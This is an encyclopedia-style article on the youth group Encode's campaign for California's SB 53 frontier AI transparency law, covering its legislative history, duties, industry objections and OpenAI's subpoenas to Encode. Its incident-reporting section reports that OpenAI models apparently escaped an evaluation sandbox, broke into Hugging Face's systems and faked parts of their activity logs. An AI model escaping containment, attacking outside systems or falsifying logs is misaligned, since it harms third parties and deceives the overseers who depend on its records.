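# Encode's campaign for California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act

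## Encode and the route from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a California law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects certain employees who act as whistleblowers. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

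Encode, a small youth-led advocacy group, was one of SB 53's three co-sponsors, the outside organisations that formally backed the bill and worked with the legislator who authored it to pass it. The other two were Economic Security California Action, whose main interest in the bill was public access to computing power, and the Secure AI Project, which concentrated on the safety practices of AI developers.

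Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. Five years later, Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that it had only three full-time employees and that Revanur was not one of them because she was still in college. Nathan Calvin, general counsel and vice president of state affairs, and Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs, led Encode's policy work. Legislative papers call the group Encode, Encode AI or Encode Justice, sometimes using all three names in the same document.

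### The bill Newsom vetoed

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, reached Newsom's desk in 2024 and went much further than SB 53. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before they began training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and it would have created a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee these rules.

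Newsom vetoed SB 1047. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the later bill, quotes his veto message at length. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he objected to the bill's use of cost and size to decide which models to regulate. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for its most basic functions. He wanted any such law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

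To get that analysis, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) notes, so it was hard to dismiss the group as serving Wiener's side.

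The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular bill. Under its motto of "trust, but verify", companies would keep choosing their own safety methods but disclose enough for outsiders to check them. The report called for transparency about a model's risks, the steps taken against them, and tests before release, whether run by the developer or an outsider. It also proposed a system for reporting harmful events, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It suggested that whistleblower protection might extend to employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks no existing law. When the draft came out in the spring, MultiState remarked on how closely its principles resembled the bill Newsom had vetoed.

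SB 53 did not resolve one of the governor's objections to SB 1047, that it selected models by size. Wiener told a committee in September 2025 that SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations matched the one in SB 1047. The final version adds a revenue test, which further concentrates its main duties on the largest companies. The big change from 2024 was that the bill required disclosure from those companies and gave the state no power to forbid a release.

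### From whistleblowers to transparency

The bill that Wiener introduced in February 2025 had two parts, both taken from SB 1047. The first protected whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. The second created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups. MultiState reported that some safety advocates were disappointed because the bill left out SB 1047's reporting and auditing rules. But it had no registered opponents in its first Senate committees, and the full Senate passed it with no votes against.

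The working group's report and a vote in the US Senate then improved the chances of a new California law on frontier models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans had put into a large budget bill. Had the moratorium survived, it might have made such a law unenforceable from the start.

On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would now require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents. He called the bill a work in progress and tied the new provisions to the working group's recommendations. By the hearing on 16 July, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group had come out against the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended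 it further.

Wiener amended the bill most heavily on 5 September, after talks with the governor's administration and others. Those changes cut back several duties and added lighter ones for smaller developers. They were large enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to its privacy committee for an extra hearing, one day before the floor vote.

The table lists the votes on SB 53 in both houses. The committee and floor votes up to May come from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the July votes from Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025) and its companion record for 16 July, and the August vote from the California Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025).

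| Date (2025) | Body | Ayes-noes | Main contents of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 13-0 | Whistleblowers, CalCompute |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13-0 | Same |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 6-0 | Same |
| 28 May | Full Senate | 37-0 | Same |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12-0 | Same |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy Committee | 10-0, five not voting | Transparency and incident reporting added |
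| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11-1 | Same, with amendments |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy Committee | 12-1 | As amended on 5 September |
| 12 September | Full Assembly | 59-7 | Same |
| 13 September | Full Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 29-8 | Same |

The Assembly's floor vote was 59-7, according to the official record in the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025), which lists the votes by name. The Senate's floor analysis gives 45-7 but notes that the roll call was not yet available, and some accounts give 57-7. The early 45-7 tally has the same number of noes as the official record, so the most likely explanation is that more members added their ayes after the first count. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) gives 29-8 for the last vote.

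Wiener's office described the result as bipartisan, which was true in the Assembly, where Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez voted for the bill. Dixon did so despite spending much of the 11 September hearing asking whether it would stifle innovation and why a malicious actor would obey it. Expanding the bill, however, ended its unanimous support. Macedo, another Republican, had supported the whistleblower version on 1 July but opposed the final version in committee and on the floor.

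### What Encode did

Encode's largest documented effort of the summer was against the federal moratorium. In its press release of 9 July, Encode AI (2025) reported leading five open letters opposing it in a month and a half, on behalf of more than 150 organisations and more than 850 parents. The letters are on record, but the release's description of Encode as "instrumental in rallying opposition" is the group's own assessment. The 99-1 vote against the moratorium is hard to credit to any one campaign, and it came after a last-minute compromise had failed.

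The best evidence of Encode's work in Sacramento is the transcript of the September hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The chair allowed two witnesses in support, with two minutes each, and Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, was one of them. He told the committee that he had been in the building a couple of weeks earlier with 20 high school and college students who had come to press for AI legislation. He made a generational argument that AI seemed to be going down the same path as unregulated social media. He also said that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.

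It is harder to tell how far Encode shaped those negotiations. Calvin later told Goldman that he had kept quiet about OpenAI's conduct, which included subpoenas to him and to Encode, while talks continued and "we were trying to get it through". Remarks like these place Encode close to the bargaining but do not identify any clause that it wrote or saved.

After the legislature passed the bill, more than 20 technology and youth-safety groups wrote to Newsom asking him to sign it. Like Billen, they suggested that children would be safer today if social media had started out with basic guardrails. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* described Encode as "one of the primary drivers" of that coalition. This is the clearest outside evidence of Encode's influence, and it is more credible than Encode's statements about itself because it is a reporter's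 judgement. However, it concerns who organised the letter, not whether the letter influenced Newsom.

In March the bill had 12 registered supporters, including its co-sponsors, and most of the others were AI safety or privacy groups. By 9 September the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 48 supporters and eight opponents. The new supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, an ironworkers' council, the California Democratic Party, Common Sense Media, the University of California and several AI startups. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, had endorsed the bill in July. These lists are a rough measure of support, since a research lab counts as much as a labour federation and the July list includes Encode under three names. But they show that support had spread well beyond people who work on catastrophic AI risks.

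All three co-sponsors share the credit for that breadth, but their visible work differed. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, used her two minutes at the hearing to speak only about CalCompute, telling the committee that Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips needed for large models while Microsoft had 1.8 million. The Secure AI Project made the detailed policy argument, at least in writing. Its joint letter with allied organisations, which the floor analysis quotes for several pages, matches the working group's recommendations to provisions of the bill. As far as the public record shows, Encode mostly mobilised students, parents and youth organisations and spoke for them.

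The statements at the signing assign credit differently. Newsom's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), presents the law as a product of the report he had commissioned and mentions none of the co-sponsors. The working group's three leaders added that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report, but did not call it a full adoption. Wiener thanked the governor for convening the group and helping to refine the bill. Revanur said that Encode was "incredibly proud to have worked with Senator Wiener and Governor Newsom".

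The most generous account of Encode's role came from a partner, Economic Security California Action. Its *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) described a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the three co-sponsors. Organisations tend to praise their partners after a shared win, and the timeline suggests that Newsom was at least as important. He vetoed the first bill, commissioned the report that gave the second one credibility, and had his staff take part in discussions of the final amendments.

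## The sponsors' case and what the law requires

### The argument for disclosure

The sponsors' argument starts from an imbalance of knowledge, since the companies that train frontier models test them and watch how they behave before anyone outside can use them. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of September 2025 quotes the governor's working group as saying that frontier labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". The group compared the situation to that of the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers did publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but the committee's staff noted that these varied widely in detail, which could falsely suggest that some models were safer than others.

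The largest developers had also promised much of what the bill would require. Encode AI said SB 53 would write into law voluntary commitments made by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Secure AI Project's joint letter, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted, called the bill's demands "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". These commitments made it hard for the companies to call the duties unworkable, but also raised the question of why a law was needed.

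The sponsors answered that a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. Careful testing takes time and bad results are embarrassing to publish, so a developer that cuts back on testing and disclosure can gain on its rivals, who then have a reason to cut back too. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that without it labs might face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes.

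Later events support this premise. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported on the Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. It had backed SB 53, so it was not neutral, but anyone can compare the companies' old and new policies.

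The sponsors therefore concluded that the state should require every large developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. No company could then gain an advantage by quietly ignoring its plan, and each would know that its rivals had to follow theirs. The joint letter stressed that the bill did not prescribe technical standards. Brookings, a think tank, described the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into obligations that others could monitor and enforce.

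Leaving the standards to the companies is also a response to what the committee's staff, borrowing from the International AI Safety Report, called an "evidence dilemma": legislators may impose useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. A disclosure law imposes little burden if the risks prove small, and gives lawmakers records from which to write stricter rules if they prove large. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defended the law on similar grounds a year after it passed, and reported that the law had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, had helped lead the working group, so the paper is not an outside assessment.

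The argument is weaker on how to check whether companies keep their word. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's paper, objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

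Letting the state fine a company for breaking its plan also gives the company a reason to write a vague one. The best reply is that the plans are public, so customers, competitors and legislators can see when a developer promises very little.

The case for CalCompute rested on the separate argument about access to computing power that Teri Olle made at the September hearing. The law gives the planning consortium 14 members, states a preference for a site within the University of California, and requires the consortium to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. But these provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. The agency responsible estimated that planning alone would cost $2.5 million.

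### Which developers and which risks

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places some duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones only on large frontier developers. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use at least the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the law can apply before the model is finished. The threshold counts the original training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning.

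A large frontier developer is one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The revenue need not come from AI, so a small lab that belongs to a big corporation counts as large. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

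Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

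- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. This follows the working group's advice to focus on the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

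The definition therefore omits harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total. It may also omit a cyberattack that a human hacker directs from start to finish, because the second item on the list requires the model to act without meaningful oversight.

### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also explain how the company uses outside assessors and draws on national and international standards and industry best practice.

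The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights (the numbers set during training that make the model work) from theft or tampering, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must set out how managers make sure that staff follow these processes and when the company will update the framework.

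The law requires a company to describe its approach to each topic but does not require any particular approach. The committee's staff wrote that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The wording seems to allow a company to write, for example, that it uses no outside assessors.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law prevents a company from ignoring its current promises but lets it replace them with weaker ones. The retreats that the Future of Life Institute described could continue under SB 53, although the public would get an explanation of any material change to a framework.

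Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also summarize in their transparency reports their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Any developer can put the required information in a system card instead of a separate document. Giving a model to an outside group mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as a release, and a company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps for its own use.

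Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must also keep the full version for five years.

### What developers must tell the state

For models that developers use internally, the law relies on confidential reports. A large frontier developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal for submitting the summaries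 and incident reports, both of which are exempt from California's public records law.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
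- a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.

A developer must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, but OES is required to review only developers' reports. From 2027, OES must send the governor and the legislature an annual summary without company names. If a federal reporting rule is at least as strict, OES can designate it as one that developers may follow instead.

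The first prominent test of these definitions came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, an OES official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of incident require injury, death or harm on a catastrophic scale, and there were no reports of any.

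The provision on deception is harder to rule out. The research nonprofit METR found that the models had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that this exclusion covered OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking. A better reason for not counting the incident might be that the deception did not show a materially increased risk of a disaster as large as the law requires, though that is a matter of judgement.

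### False statements and penalties

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The law provides for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company can incur the penalty by failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, which is also how the law firm O'Melveny reads it.

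Enforcement also depends on staff. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, told legislators it would need eight positions and about $2 million a year for its work on the bill, and that it could not absorb the cost. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job the final text gives to OES.

SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. When the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, the first page of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

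### Two developers compared

Suppose two independent companies each release a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. One had $200 million in revenue the year before, and the other had $600 million.

| Duty or penalty | $200 million developer | $600 million developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
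| Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Send OES summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

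If both companies find in testing that their models could give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon, SB 53 does not forbid either from releasing its model. The smaller company does not have to mention the finding in its transparency report, but it must not mislead the public about the danger. The larger one must summarise the assessment and its result, with redactions if the details would endanger public safety.

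Whether the larger company can release the model without a penalty depends on what it has promised. If its framework commits it to withhold such a model until outside experts have tested the safeguards, and it releases the model without that testing, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for that violation, even if nobody is harmed. That maximum is about 0.17% of the company's annual revenue. If the framework contains no such commitment, the company can release the same model without breaking SB 53, as long as it makes the required disclosures and follows the rest of its framework.

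## Industry positions and OpenAI's dispute with Encode

### The trade groups' objections

The most detailed case against SB 53 came from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints much of their joint letter. They wrote it after the amendments of 5 September, and Wiener made no more changes before the final votes, so the provisions they criticised became law. Amendments had already removed other contested provisions, including independent audits, a maximum penalty of $10 million and a duty to publish risk assessments for models used in-house.

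The trade groups wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They argued that small developers can build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They could also quote the report by the governor's working group, which the bill's sponsors had themselves relied on. The report cautioned that criteria based on a developer's size might miss important small developers and catch large firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

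SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which partly answers the trade groups' objection. Anthropic defended the lighter treatment of smaller companies by arguing that they were less likely to build powerful models. The committee's staff pointed out that the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations could tie the definitions to what a model can do. Even so, a well-funded startup with little revenue could train a model as capable as any on the market without having to publish a safety framework. The trade groups were right about that gap, but closing it would have required putting the heavier duties on more companies.

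They also complained that the bill overlooked businesses that adapt a finished model, sometimes making it riskier. They asked for a clause ending the original developer's duties once an unaffiliated company had substantially modified its model. The law has no such clause. It excludes some harm from models combined with other software, but it is still unclear whether the original developer must report a disaster caused by a freely downloadable model after someone else has stripped its safeguards.

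The trade groups' main worry about secrecy was the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. They called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the documents. They also wanted companies to be able to leave out confidential information without justifying each redaction.

The law addresses much of this concern. The schedule is flexible, and OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff who need to know the contents. The state can pass incident and whistleblower reports to other officials, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Someone could still steal the files, but removing the duty to justify redactions would have made it much harder for outsiders to tell a real secret from an embarrassing test result.

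The trade groups' objection to the penalties was more practical. They said a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it. They also thought the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents was too rigid, since a company might not know all the facts by then.

SB 53 gives developers no such period to correct violations, but the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a developer can amend an incident report when it learns more. New York's legislature had just passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour deadline and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. A short period to correct clerical mistakes would have done the public little harm, but sixty days to correct any violation would have let a company release a model without the required report and publish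 the report two months later.

Finally, the trade groups objected to the bill's whistleblower provisions. California already protects employees who report illegal conduct or unsafe working conditions, and the groups saw no reason for special rules in one industry. They also said the bill's standard, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, was too subjective for research in which experts often disagree about what is risky.

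The working group had already answered the first half of this objection by pointing out that a company may break no law when it releases a model in breach of its own safety policy. An employee who reports the breach may therefore have no protection under older rules. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that there is such a danger or that the company has broken the act. This standard calls for judgement, but it does not require proof. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

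### Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

Unlike the trade groups, Anthropic endorsed the bill. It told the committee that SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and that it would make practices the company already followed mandatory for all its large competitors. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but said that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one.

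The endorsement was also in Anthropic's interest. The company already published detailed system cards and a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it would need to change little to comply, while rivals that published less would have more to do. That interest does not make Anthropic's argument wrong, and the endorsement is good evidence that at least one frontier developer thought the duties workable. Meta, which had not publicly backed the bill, called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation after Newsom signed it.

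OpenAI took a less direct position. While the bill was being negotiated, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office asking California to treat some companies as already compliant. Goldman reported that these were companies that had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. A former AI policy researcher posted the letter on X in early September.

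A reasonable argument for the proposal is that a company that has already explained its safety practices to one government gains little by doing so again in a different format, and the public may gain little too. Calvin objected that the proposal could exempt OpenAI and other major developers from the bill's main requirements. For example, a voluntary agreement to let a federal agency test models would not necessarily require a company to publish a safety plan, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers.

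OpenAI would have benefited immediately from its own proposal. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later wrote that the company had been among the first to sign the EU code and was one of the few whose models the American and British government institutes tested. He cited this as proof of good faith, but it also suggests that OpenAI already met the conditions it was proposing.

The legislature adopted a much narrower version of the idea. OES can accept a federal standard only for incident reporting. The standard may be a law, regulation or guidance document, but it must be at least as strict as California's and meant to address catastrophic risk. Joining the EU code does not count, and signing an agreement has no automatic effect. Developers must publish their frameworks and transparency reports even if OES uses this power.

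Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote after the signing that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53 and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmony with federal standards. Calvin said he laughed out loud when he read this. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI is not on the committee's list of registered opponents, which supports Kwon's claim in a narrow sense, but a company can stay off that list and still ask for an exemption that would remove most of a bill's effect on it.

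### The subpoenas

The dispute between OpenAI and Encode began before Wiener introduced SB 53. Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, was suing the company over its plan to become a for-profit business. On 29 December 2024, Encode (2024) announced that it had filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case, asking the court to block the change. Encode argued that the change would undermine OpenAI's commitment to public safety. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's request that sought to stop the change.

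The court accepted the brief, but in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring. She ruled that Musk had not shown he was likely to win, but offered to hold an early trial (Fortune, 2025). Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI and had reportedly tried to bring in Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassment.

According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), OpenAI served two subpoenas demanding documents in early August 2025, one to Encode and one to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. SB 53 was then in the Assembly, a month before the final votes.

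Kwon later published the nine requests in the subpoena. The blogger thezvi reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*, a post that is hostile to OpenAI but quotes Kwon at length.

| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Limited to Musk, his associates or Meta? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Records of coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's work on OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, apart from the institute |
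| 3 | Communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, apart from the institute |
| 4 | Records of donations, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | The names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure and possible changes to it | No |
| 7 | All documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any coordination with Musk | No |
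| 8 | Records of Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | All documents about the February 2025 bid for OpenAI or any other bid | No |

The seventh request matters most to the history of the bill. Read literally, it covered Encode's messages to legislators, its strategy with the other co-sponsors, and anything current or former OpenAI employees had told Encode about SB 53, whether or not Musk was involved.

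Encode refused to hand over documents. Calvin said Encode had sent a formal objection and told OpenAI that Musk did not fund it, but OpenAI never replied. Kwon's account differs mainly in tone. He wrote that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, that the exchanges had been civil, and that the period for gathering evidence had since closed.

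OpenAI targeted other critics besides Encode and said it wanted to know who was paying them all. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary accused the critics of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on that question. She wanted to find out whether their backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

Calvin gave his full account on 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He wrote on X that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and suggest that Musk was behind them all. He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and had nothing to do with SB 53. Calvin conceded that a subpoena to Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk might have been in good faith, but he objected to the demand for his private communications about a bill that legislators were still debating.

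Kwon replied that Encode had chosen to support Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said it was misleading to focus on the word "all" because lawyers usually begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that the deputy was working for a company that delivers legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

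The best rebuttal came from Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped some of the subpoenaed groups campaign against the company's restructuring. Page agreed that OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to narrowly drawn information about harassment by Musk. But he said it was highly unusual to subpoena an organisation for filing an amicus brief, which does not make it a party to the case. He added that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding.

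Page also named three other groups that had received subpoenas without filing amicus briefs in the case: the Midas Project, Eko and LASST. All three, like Encode, had criticised OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had sought records about legislation from LASST as well as Encode, asking LASST about SB 1047 and another California bill, AB 501. Kwon answered that several organisations had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised the same questions about money and coordination. He pointed out that the subpoena to Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, did not mention SB 53.

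Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the company. He wrote that speaking up was "possibly a risk to my whole career" but that the episode "doesn't seem great". He accepted that Musk wanted to harm OpenAI and that the company had good reason to join debates over AI laws, but said it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He did not claim to know why OpenAI's lawyers had drafted the requests.

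No public ruling has settled whether OpenAI was entitled to Encode's documents. The closest decision came on 29 August 2025, when a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from gathering further evidence on Musk's bid and any role Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The decision overlapped with some of the requests to Encode but did not address whether those requests were proper. Calvin also wrote that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI over its conduct in the evidence-gathering process "more broadly", but that was not a ruling about Encode either.

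OpenAI won the main case in 2026 because Musk had sued too late, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026). That outcome does not resolve the dispute over the subpoenas.

The documents therefore prove Calvin's central factual claim, that OpenAI demanded all his communications about SB 53 while the legislature was considering it, not just those concerning Musk. They do not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate him or weaken the campaign. OpenAI has not produced evidence that Musk or a competitor was behind Encode.

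The breadth of the requests and the choice of targets make intimidation a plausible motive, but there are other explanations. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years and never seen a company behave this way, thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. OpenAI's silence after Encode objected is hard to interpret, because a company determined to get the information and one determined to wear down a small opponent could both have asked a judge to order its release.

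Whatever the motive, the subpoenas burdened Encode. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his professional life, and Page said the subpoenas would probably act as a tax on criticism because lawyers are expensive. Encode continued to campaign, and Calvin kept the dispute from overshadowing the bill by staying quiet about it until the signing.

### State or federal rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. But Anthropic accepted a California law until Congress acted, while OpenAI wanted the state to defer to federal arrangements that were still voluntary. SB 53 limits the patchwork within California by overriding local regulation of frontier models.

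In December 2025, months after the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, President Donald Trump tried to curb those laws by executive order. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court and directed officials to identify the ones his administration considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need an act of Congress or a court ruling to displace SB 53.

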